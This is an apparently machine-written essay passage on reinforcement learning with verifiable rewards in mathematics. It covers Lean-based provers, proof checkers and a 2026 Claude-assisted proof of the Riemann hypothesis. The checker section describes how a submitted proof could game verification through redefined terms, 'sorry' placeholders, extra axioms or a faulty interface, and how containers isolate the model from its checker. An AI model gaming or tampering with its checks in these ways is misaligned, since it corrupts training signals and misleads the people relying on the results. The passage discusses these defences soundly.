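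AlphaProof then searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves, with a tactic as the move and a list of goals as the position. The model proposes several tactics for a goal, Lean runs them immediately, and the search discards any that are invalid. A valid tactic may finish the goal, change it or split it. Induction, for example, splits a goal into a base case and an inductive step, which the search can explore separately. The search needs only one working tactic for each goal, but it has to prove every goal that tactic leaves.

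In Kripner and Straka's version, the reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree, and a second output of the network, the critic, estimates this reward for unfinished branches. The smallest depth at which a goal g can be proved is

d(g) = 1 + min_t max_i d(g_i),

where t ranges over the valid tactics and the g_i are the goals that t leaves. (If t leaves none, the maximum counts as zero.) Suppose one tactic leaves a single goal that takes a chain of six more tactics, while another leaves two goals that take chains of three and four. The first proof has seven tactics and the second has eight, but their depths are 7 and 5, so the reward favors the second. Splitting a problem into independent parts therefore pays off even when it makes the proof slightly longer.

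Checking a proof in Lean gives the model much more information than the single score GRPO uses for a whole answer. Lean identifies the step that failed, and a finished proof shows how many steps remained at each goal.

The search also produces the training data. AlphaProof learned from each proof that Lean accepted, which made it better at finding later ones. Kripner and Straka's program less often selects theorems it has proved several times in a row or has never proved, so it spends most of its effort on theorems it can still learn from. Their model learned first from human-written mathematics and Lean proofs, because producing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. In starting from human work, formal provers resemble AlphaGo Master more than AlphaGo Zero.

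AlphaProof continued to train during the contest. When it could not solve an olympiad problem, it generated variations of it, tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from the successes until it found a full solution to the original. For example, it might try a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers or for numbers below some limit. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave these examples in a podcast, and Jason Rute relayed them in the online discussion that includes Myers and Buzzard. If every attempt at a problem fails, the system gets no signal to learn from. The variations are one way around this, because they form a curriculum leading to that problem, and no person has to write it.

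At the 2024 IMO, people translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and a number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 points was at the top of the silver range, one point short of gold. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, while the students had nine hours in total. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped score the solutions, said that one non-obvious construction was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

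In 2024 this was the best result any AI system had achieved at the olympiad. It is now mainly of historical interest because later systems score higher and many of them work differently.

### From specialized provers to general models

According to Lean FRO, ByteDance's Seed-Prover used Lean to win silver at the 2025 olympiad, and Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, used it to win gold.

Seed-Prover is closer to R1 than to AlphaProof. It writes out a chain of thought, which its developers refined with reinforcement learning, and makes heavy use of Lean's feedback. Kripner and Straka report that it proved 99.6% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection from olympiads and undergraduate courses. Their own small system scored 50.8% on MiniF2F. A later version of Seed-Prover, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, according to *Automated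 Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

Aristotle kept more of AlphaProof's design. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes it as combining a fine-tuned model that guides a tree search with a component that reasons informally. Since search and informal reasoning both contributed, any reinforcement learning in its training explains at most part of the gold medal result.

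AxiomProver, from the company Axiom, solved eight of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam during the contest and the other four afterward. Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12, but its main model was Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model working as a coding agent, with help from other general-purpose models.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026, a system that combines the two approaches. The general model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes Lean proofs and uses the error messages to repair them. The full version can also ask AlphaProof to fill in missing parts, and it keeps a shared population of partial proofs, which other models rank. It proved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and settled 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). But The Decoder's *Google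 Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that, in a later test, the simplest version, with only Gemini and Lean's feedback, could prove the same nine problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

General models have since done better without AlphaProof. Adamczewski gave Claude Opus 4.8 a simple set of tools and at most $50 for each of the same 492 conjectures, and it settled 147. Part of that improvement probably comes from the model, which was about three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by using the same model as AlphaProof Nexus on five Erdős problems. Their program, also called h1, lets a model edit a Lean file, see the errors, summarize what it has learned and try again. It succeeded more often than the full AlphaProof Nexus system for the same money.

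The h1 results also show how far the field has moved since 2024. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved all six problems from the 2026 IMO. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 past Putnam problems in a standard collection, and Moalla and colleagues say the other two can't be solved as written. AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research conjectures that already had human proofs. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, h1 matched that score at an estimated spending limit below $0.30 per problem, and it solved 78 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Single attempts at the hardest problems it solved still ran for up to 95 hours.

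So a strong prover in 2026 doesn't need AlphaProof's kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own search in Lean. These systems use Lean mainly to check attempts while the model is working, much as NVIDIA's system used the judge's scores at the informatics olympiad. The general models were also trained with reinforcement learning, but their developers rarely disclose what they rewarded. The scores are therefore strong evidence of what a model can do with a reliable checker available, but weaker evidence that training on a checker's results helps.

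### What a Lean certificate leaves open

When Lean accepts a proof, it has checked only that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file.

The formal statement may not mean the same thing as the original problem, even if a translator copies the formula symbol by symbol. On paper, (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n, including zero. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0 and the equation is false at n = 0.

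Such errors also affect famous problems. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems in Lean, and it found short disproofs of several statements, including the Poincaré conjecture. The Lean version lacked a hypothesis, and the error was easy to notice because mathematicians had proved the real conjecture long before. An error that makes an open problem easier is more dangerous, because the proof looks like a real solution. Adamczewski expects mistranslated conjectures to be easier to settle than correct ones. He did not check the 492 translations himself, but people reviewed the 44 that AlphaProof Nexus had settled and found no errors. Conjectures about whole-number sequences are also less prone to translation errors, because they use few complicated definitions.

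A Lean proof may also rest on an extra assumption. An author can declare a new axiom or write the placeholder "sorry" in place of any missing step. A file containing "sorry" can compile with only a warning, even if the difficult part of the proof is missing.

A certificate also doesn't show whether a result is interesting. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, gives the example of 17 + 18 = 35, which Lean can certify. A certified result may not be new, either. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle then translated the proofs into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of the problems, number 397, had already appeared on a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team.

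People may also have every reason to believe a proof without understanding it. One proof submitted in July 2026, on Erdős's unit-distance problem, was 1.2 million lines long, more than half the size of Mathlib as of 2025. A Lean proof meant to translate a published one can also be correct without using the same argument. *AIProver* (2026) uses a separate judge to check whether the arguments match.

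### How checkers test a proof

Software can check whether a proof uses extra assumptions and whether it proves the exact formal statement posed. Adamczewski used SafeVerify, a checker that compares each submission with a trusted copy of the problem. The theorem must have the same name and exactly the same type, and every definition it depends on must match, since a submission could otherwise redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial.

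SafeVerify then lists the axioms the proof relies on and allows only Lean's standard three. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, another lets equivalent objects be treated as one, and the third is the axiom of choice. "Sorry" counts as a further axiom, so it appears in the list. SafeVerify also rejects a shortcut that accepts the result of compiled code without having the kernel check the calculation.

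Finally, SafeVerify runs the whole proof through a fresh copy of the kernel, in case the submitted code bypassed the first copy's checks. Adamczewski also ran the model, the proof compilation and the checker in three separate containers with no network access, so that the model could not tamper with the software that checked its proofs. He still has to trust the kernel, SafeVerify and the separation between the containers.

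Independently written kernels reduce this dependence, because a false theorem would have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share the same bug. The Lean community gained a public benchmark for such programs, the Lean Kernel Arena, in April 2026. Comparator, a checker launched in June, exports each proof and checks it again independently. When Adamczewski ran the Opus 4.8 proofs through Comparator, the total fell from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources.

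The software around the kernel can be less reliable than the kernel. Kripner and Straka found that a widely used interface for running Lean interactively accepted invalid proofs. They fixed the problem and verified every proof their system found by exporting it as ordinary Lean code. Without the fix, their training could have rewarded invalid proofs.

None of these tests can check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. For a famous problem, somebody has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is still far less work than reading the proof.

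### The difficulty of putting mathematics into Lean

A prover can only work on a problem that someone has stated formally. Mathlib still lacks the definitions needed for parts of mathematics, and adding one usually means proving its basic properties as well. The Decoder notes that AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems split into manageable parts. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not expect AlphaProof Nexus to solve problems that need extensive new theory.

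Even when the definitions exist, translating a proof into formal language can be laborious. *OpenProver* (2026) notes that formalizing a proof is often harder than finding it in ordinary language. *FormaTheoria* (2026) says a single substantial theorem can take up to tens of thousands of lines of Lean. The system in *LeanMarathon* needed about 27,000 lines to formalize seven theorems from two research papers, and Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

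Formal scores may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean. This probably helps explain why h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol settled several open problems but proved only 14 of 23 theorems in a collection at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The theorems in such exams are well known, but many depend on a lot of theory.

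The gap is narrowing because models can now help build the missing theory. In December 2023, mathematicians started a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof draws on large areas of modern number theory. According to Lean FRO, Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of the theorem in September 2026.

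## Open problems solved in 2026

Open problems are a harder test of premise 3 than contests, provided that nobody has already solved them. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed. The literature search was useful, but GPT-5 had proved nothing new.

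### From unit distances to fluid flow

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit-distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

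In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's top model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The 87-year-old conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches area or volume around each point. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map (x, y) → (x − y², y) reverses it. The conjecture was that a polynomial reverse exists whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero. One map that has such a determinant and sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it. Such a map can be very hard to find, but a computer algebra program can easily confirm both properties.

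The next target was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that they were "totally inaccessible to computers". One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equation for the velocity u of a fluid such as water,

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,

where p is the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. The term νΔu evens out differences in velocity, while (u·∇)u can concentrate them. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time. The official problem accepts a breakdown under a smooth outside force as an answer, although a breakdown without any force would be more remarkable.

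On 1 September, OpenAI set an internal model to work on several mathematical problems, with millions of dollars' worth of computing. A week later, the company announced that it had resolved the forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The model took 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

Alpöge had spent a year on the same question with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and on the day of OpenAI's announcement the two posted papers showing that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth force. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Buckmaster alleged Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had urged him to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

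Critics also claimed that OpenAI had relied on researchers' earlier work more than it acknowledged. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, relaying a BBC report of 2 December, adds that researchers were not yet as confident in OpenAI's proof as in the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The September result is therefore impressive but somewhat ambiguous evidence for premise 3, because outsiders can't easily separate the model's contribution from the human work it started from.

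On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Understanding AI reported 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and Lean has at least verified their formal statements. OpenAI cautioned that the others could contain errors, and experts have to check those by reading them, which takes far longer than the model took to write them.

The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the model's 199-page explanation of it. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that he had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime.

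### What the Riemann hypothesis is about

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function can be written in two ways:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … = ∏ 1/(1 − p^(−s)).

The sum runs over all positive whole numbers and the product over all primes p, so facts about the function can reveal facts about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

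The positions of the Riemann zeta function's zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from the expected number. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives an example: Gauss's method predicts about 78,627 primes below one million, 129 more than the actual 78,498. If a zero has real part θ, the error for primes up to X must sometimes grow roughly as fast as X^θ. The zeros other than −2, −4 and so on lie symmetrically around 1/2, so the largest θ cannot be less than 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis therefore amounts to the claim that the primes follow their expected distribution as closely as they can.

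The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that θ be below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, the error in the estimated number of primes up to 10¹⁰⁰ could be around 10⁹⁰. Under the full hypothesis, the error is around 10⁵⁰, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. Keating called the step from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to the full one "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the first proof.

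A generalized version of the Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that describe how primes divide among groups such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems by assuming one version or the other. A proof of either version therefore also proves the theorems that assume it.

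### How Alpöge and Claude found a proof

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines on his website. He wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. He also claimed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

The blogger thezvi reproduces much of the note in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI made an announcement about a "Stepanov determinant". His own argument also builds on Sergei Stepanov's work, so a rival company's model may have supplied part of the starting point. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge tried various approaches during October, had the decisive breakthrough on 15 November, and reached the generalized version the next day.

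Stepanov had found a new proof in 1969 of a similar theorem about finite number systems. In such a system, with q elements, the problem is to show that the number N of solutions to an equation is close to q. Stepanov constructed a function that is zero at every solution, and zero there with a high multiplicity m. Multiplicity counts how flat a function is at a zero. For example, (t − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at t = 1, because the function and its first two derivatives all vanish there. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. Each solution uses up m of them, so

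m × N ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

With a well-chosen function, D/m is at most q plus a multiple of √q. The √q term is the counterpart of the √X error that the Riemann hypothesis allows in the count of primes up to X.

The method does not carry over directly, because nobody can differentiate a whole number, and without derivatives there is no obvious notion of multiplicity. Alpöge writes that he first saw how to combine two different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to an analogous setting for the real problem. There, a chain of *theta lifts* replaced multiplicity. A theta lift converts one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function that carries information about whole numbers, into another with a different group of symmetries.

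Alpöge's method works with the von Mangoldt sum, which adds log p for every power of a prime p up to X. Up to 10, for example, the sum is 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 ≈ 7.83. The length of the chain was still undecided, and Claude proposed √X, so a sum up to a trillion would need about a million lifts. Alpöge presents this as one of tens of suggestions that left him in awe, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

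His description is an uncertain sketch. In a footnote, he concedes that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He adds that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

### Who has checked the proof

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. They applied four criteria from a blog post published on 12 November, before the release. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints in full.

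The first criterion was that the formal statement should match the famous problem. Alpöge had not written his own version. He used the definition that was already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, and which is short enough to read:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. Millions of lines of proof may be impossible to read, but a mathematician can check in a few minutes that these two lines state Riemann's hypothesis. The definition of the zeta function also needs checking, but that is a small job too.

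Dozens of people reported that the library compiled, and they obtained the same exported proof. To check that the code proved the right theorem, the community isolated Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

Finally, several independent programs had to accept the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel and checkers written by other people in different programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. This addresses the worry that the proof might exploit a flaw in Lean's logic. The programs checked an inert export, so malicious code in the library could not interfere with them.

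Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a separate log of his checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 files of the library compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. HeadTopics reports that the checker nanoda accepted the proof in less than 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. Another program, lean4lean, first reached its computation limit on five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reports that Sutherland told Bloomberg he had seen at least three verifications by other professional mathematicians.

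According to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some of Sutherland's own checks were still running on 22 November, including one of the complete export with the official kernel. The finished checks had found no errors. They cover the generalized hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader families of functions to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

After so many independent checks, an undetected mistake is very unlikely. Claude's part in writing the code doesn't make the checking circular. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a language model is a statistical system, whereas the checker applies fixed logical rules literally.

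### A correct proof that nobody can yet explain

Alpöge has not published a version in ordinary language. He said the machine-written draft was more than 250,000 pages long and called it an unreadable "travesty of 'slop'". The exact length is doubtful, because International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologized for a joke about the figure. He says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

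Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what the proof is. Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a theorem is true. Alex Kontorovich, who quickly accepted that the problem was solved, told Golden that he did not yet understand the proof and would have to do the work himself (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

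This is a serious complaint about the proof as mathematics, but it does little to defend the imitation ceiling. The ceiling is a limit on what a model can produce, and a proof can be valid even if its readers are slow to follow it. If anything, one would expect a system that had surpassed the best experts to produce work that takes them months to understand.

The result is limited evidence of Claude's other skills. Claude helped solve a problem that the best humans had failed to solve, and it wrote 17 million lines that passed a machine check, but it could not write an explanation that satisfied its own collaborator. A great mathematician can usually explain a discovery to colleagues, so Claude was still far below the best humans at exposition.

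The proof may soon become easier to understand. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods. Datta reports that one team has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million, and found it correct. No other account confirms this, but it would fit Alpöge's expectation that others will greatly simplify the proof. If the report is right, most of the original lines were unnecessary, and the difficulty of reading them is little evidence that the ideas are deep.

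The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its president, Martin Bridson, had called the announcement one "of historic significance" and warned that real understanding would take a long time. Under the prize rules, the institute considers an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept the result. Even if a paper appeared immediately, the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028. The delay reflects this procedure more than any known doubt about the proof. On 2 December, Bridson told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge was eligible, because it had drawn up the rules before the age of AI.

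### The human share

A sceptic can reasonably call the proof a human achievement made with a powerful tool. Alpöge is an exceptional number theorist who graduated at the top of his class at Harvard and took his doctorate at Princeton. After his first degree, he told a television interviewer that he dreamed of solving this problem. Hindustan Times reports that he has not disclosed his prompts or computing budget, and that Claude was clearly not working autonomously.

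Two facts count against giving Alpöge all the credit. He says he does not fully understand steps that Claude contributed, and a person can hardly dictate an argument he has not mastered. Experts, many of them as gifted as Alpöge, had also failed for 167 years without a model's help. Whatever changed in the autumn of 2026 must have come largely from the model.

The evidence for how Alpöge and Claude divided the work comes mostly from Alpöge himself. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he published the day after the company's record stock-market debut, although he regretted the timing and rejected a cynical reading of it. Lean can verify the proof but can't show who thought of each step. If Anthropic released the prompts and the model's replies, other number theorists could judge how much of the solution he had revealed in his questions.

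OpenAI's results depend less on the testimony of one expert. OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes result as the work of AI agents, and nobody could easily have guided a model step by step through the hundreds of problems in the October release. But there is a dispute over earlier human work, and the results include proofs that nobody has yet formalized. The Riemann hypothesis result has the strongest verification but also the largest known human contribution, so neither case by itself proves that a model working alone surpasses the best mathematicians.

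A human may also have been close to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing one without AI assistance and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He released the 940-page manuscript on the day of the announcement, although he said it was unfinished and had a number of problems. If he can repair it, then a human could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and the machine-assisted proof merely came first. That would make the machine-assisted proof less spectacular, but it still would not be imitation, because Masullo's approach is different.

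### Known techniques and new ideas

Another defense of the imitation ceiling is that the models only recombine what people had written. The quasi-Riemann proof fits that description quite well. Keating says it uses many things people had toyed with, but that they perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put them together.

He thinks the proof of the full hypothesis has "completely different ingredients", though he was judging at first glance. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques. Of the parts Alpöge describes, Stepanov's method and theta lifts are old, but he calls one of the two ideas in his toy setting new. The use of theta lifts in place of multiplicity, with a chain of length √X, also seems to be new.

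Before the proof, experts mostly expected it to require new mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March that people prized such problems partly because they were "pretty sure" a solution would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In October, he suggested that people and AI might find a proof by 2050. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2035. Claude itself, when asked, put the probability of a proof within the next 40 days at 0.05%.

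Tao remains unconvinced that the models are building theories. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying mathematicians had learned almost nothing from what Alpöge and Claude did, which he compared to strip-mining. Mathematicians may learn more as they read the proof, but his remark fairly describes its value to them in the first days.

If every ingredient turns out to be old, the skill version of the imitation ceiling would survive only in a narrow form, that a model cannot go beyond the building blocks in its training text. This is a much weaker claim. Mathematicians had the same building blocks, in many cases for half a century, and did not find the combination. Much of human mathematics also consists of combining known methods in new ways. Such a limit would still permit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it gives little reason to expect models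 to stay at the human level.

### The failures behind the successes

Companies have much more reason to announce proofs than failed attempts, so a list of solved problems doesn't show a model's success rate. A model that solved ten open problems in ten attempts would be much more reliable than one that solved ten in 10,000, but their published proofs could look the same.

Selection does not affect the output version of the ceiling, because one valid counterexample refutes it however many failures came before. Selection would matter if the successes might be luck, but a proof of 17 million lines is too long to find by guessing.

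A subtler version of the objection, that the models solve problems that happen to be easy for machines, is much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis than for many earlier results. Mathematicians have published thousands of open problems, and some must have short solutions that people overlooked or never seriously looked for. That could plausibly explain many of the earlier results, but people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, as thezvi quotes him, calls it the one mathematical result that people had named beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

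Selection still matters for judging how useful the models are, because the celebrated cases don't show how likely Claude is to solve a problem a mathematician brings to it, or how much the attempt would cost. According to Globes, the BBC cites estimates that companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for such problems.

### How much is owed to reinforcement learning

Premise 3 requires results that surpass the best humans, and a mathematician working with a model has clearly achieved this on the Riemann hypothesis. To support RLVR as the answer to the imitation ceiling, the results should also be due to RLVR, but the documentation on this point is poor.

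International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not identify the version of Claude. The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026) reports that he used a non-public variant over six weeks. Outsiders therefore cannot look up how Anthropic trained it or which rewards were used. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model is also internal. The public accounts of both results describe how long the models worked and what they found, but don't attribute the success to a particular part of the training.

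It is still reasonable to infer that reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI credited it for o1's reasoning and again for its 2025 olympiad result, and a company is unlikely to have abandoned such a successful method a year later. Automatic checks are also easiest to obtain in mathematics. But this inference rests on the companies' general practice. Even if it is right, it does not show whether the rewards came from answer keys, Lean or another model's judgement of written proofs, and only the first two are clearly RLVR.

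The role of computation at inference time is better documented. OpenAI's model ran for 88 hours at high cost. If Claude wrote the Riemann hypothesis library between 6 October and 20 November, it averaged almost 390,000 lines a day. This suggests that many copies of the model worked in parallel, although Alpöge has not disclosed how he organized the work.

Feedback from Lean probably helped a great deal too, and a simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that a proof has 10,000 steps and that the model gets each one right with a probability of 99.9%. Without a check, it gets all of them right with a probability of

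0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.0045%.

If Lean identifies each faulty step and the model gets one more independent attempt at it, the chance that a given step fails twice is one in a million, and the whole proof has about a 99% chance of succeeding. This improvement requires no training. Real proofs are harder to correct this way, because Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it helps complete the proof. Alpöge reports that he and Claude formalized the complete argument, but does not say whether Lean's error messages also guided the search for its main ideas.

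Many of the proof's ideas may have come from the base model. Maynard remarks that the proof seems to use "an awful lot of mathematics", and Alpöge describes it as bringing together far more of number theory than he had expected. Few people have such broad knowledge, but the mathematical literature used to train the model covers all of it. This is an advantage of learning from human text, which was supposed to impose the ceiling. The knowledge was there before reinforcement learning, which may have taught the model to use it over long stretches of reasoning.

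The results of 2026 can't settle whether training creates new ability or sharpens ability the base model already had. Testing this would require giving the same open problem to the base model and the trained model, with equal computation and equal access to Lean. Only the companies can run that experiment on their best models. If the base model would have found the √X chain once in a million attempts, sharpening was enough to produce it.

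Claude succeeded at producing a proof, which a program can check, but failed at explaining it, a task only a reader can judge. This pattern would be expected of a model whose training had rewarded checkable results. It is weak evidence of such training, however, because a proof in its first, unsimplified form might be hard for anyone to explain, and people who make discoveries often need years to present them clearly.

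## What makes a check good enough to train on

Premise 4 is that the method can be applied in the fields that matter. RLVR does not need human solutions to copy, but it does need a check, so it is limited by the quality of the check instead of by human examples. Training makes a model better at passing the check, which improves its performance on the task only to the extent that passing the check corresponds to doing the task well.

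### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it. He calls this *verifier's law*. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, and he gives five conditions for a task to be easy to train on.

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
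2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, so that a better attempt earns a higher score.

Most benchmarks fail the last condition because they mark each answer right or wrong, though Wei notes that averaging over many problems still gives a graded score. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), has a similar list but adds that the task must be resettable, so that the model can start again from the same point.

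Applied to five tasks, these conditions give roughly the following ranking.

| Task | Agreed standard | Time to check | Reliability of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | Yes | A fraction of a second | Practically perfect |
| Proof in Lean | Yes, for a given formal statement | Usually seconds or minutes | Very high, if the statement is the intended one |
| Program with tests | Mostly | Seconds or minutes | Depends on the tests |
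| Essay | Only in part | Minutes to read, often far longer to verify the facts | Readers disagree |
| Business plan | Profit, eventually | Years | Luck and the wider economy affect the result |

The order of the last two is debatable. Profit is a clearer standard than good writing, but nobody can found the same company a thousand times under the same conditions. A model can grade an essay in seconds against a list of criteria, though its mistakes become errors in the check.

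The sum comes first in the table, but it is useless for getting past the imitation ceiling, because a program checks it by doing the addition and so already has the answer. For training to take a model beyond what people can do, the task also needs what Wei calls asymmetry of verification, meaning that checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Sudokus and hard theorems stated in Lean both have this property.

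People can prepare in advance to make a solution easier to check than to find. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. But only the tests can verify a solution that nobody has found yet.

Models can also write checks. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write small programs that each generate one kind of puzzle and check the answers. In one puzzle, the solver must find the lowest-sum path through a grid of numbers. After filtering, 418 programs remained, and the team used 16,000 of their puzzles to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, rose from 65.9% to 75.2%, a relative gain of 14%. The relative gain was only 4% when the team instead rewarded agreement with model-written answers. A model can thus write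 a reliable check for a puzzle that it often gets wrong when it reasons in words, so its mistakes don't limit the model it trains. In the grid puzzle, though, the check works because a standard algorithm already finds the best path.

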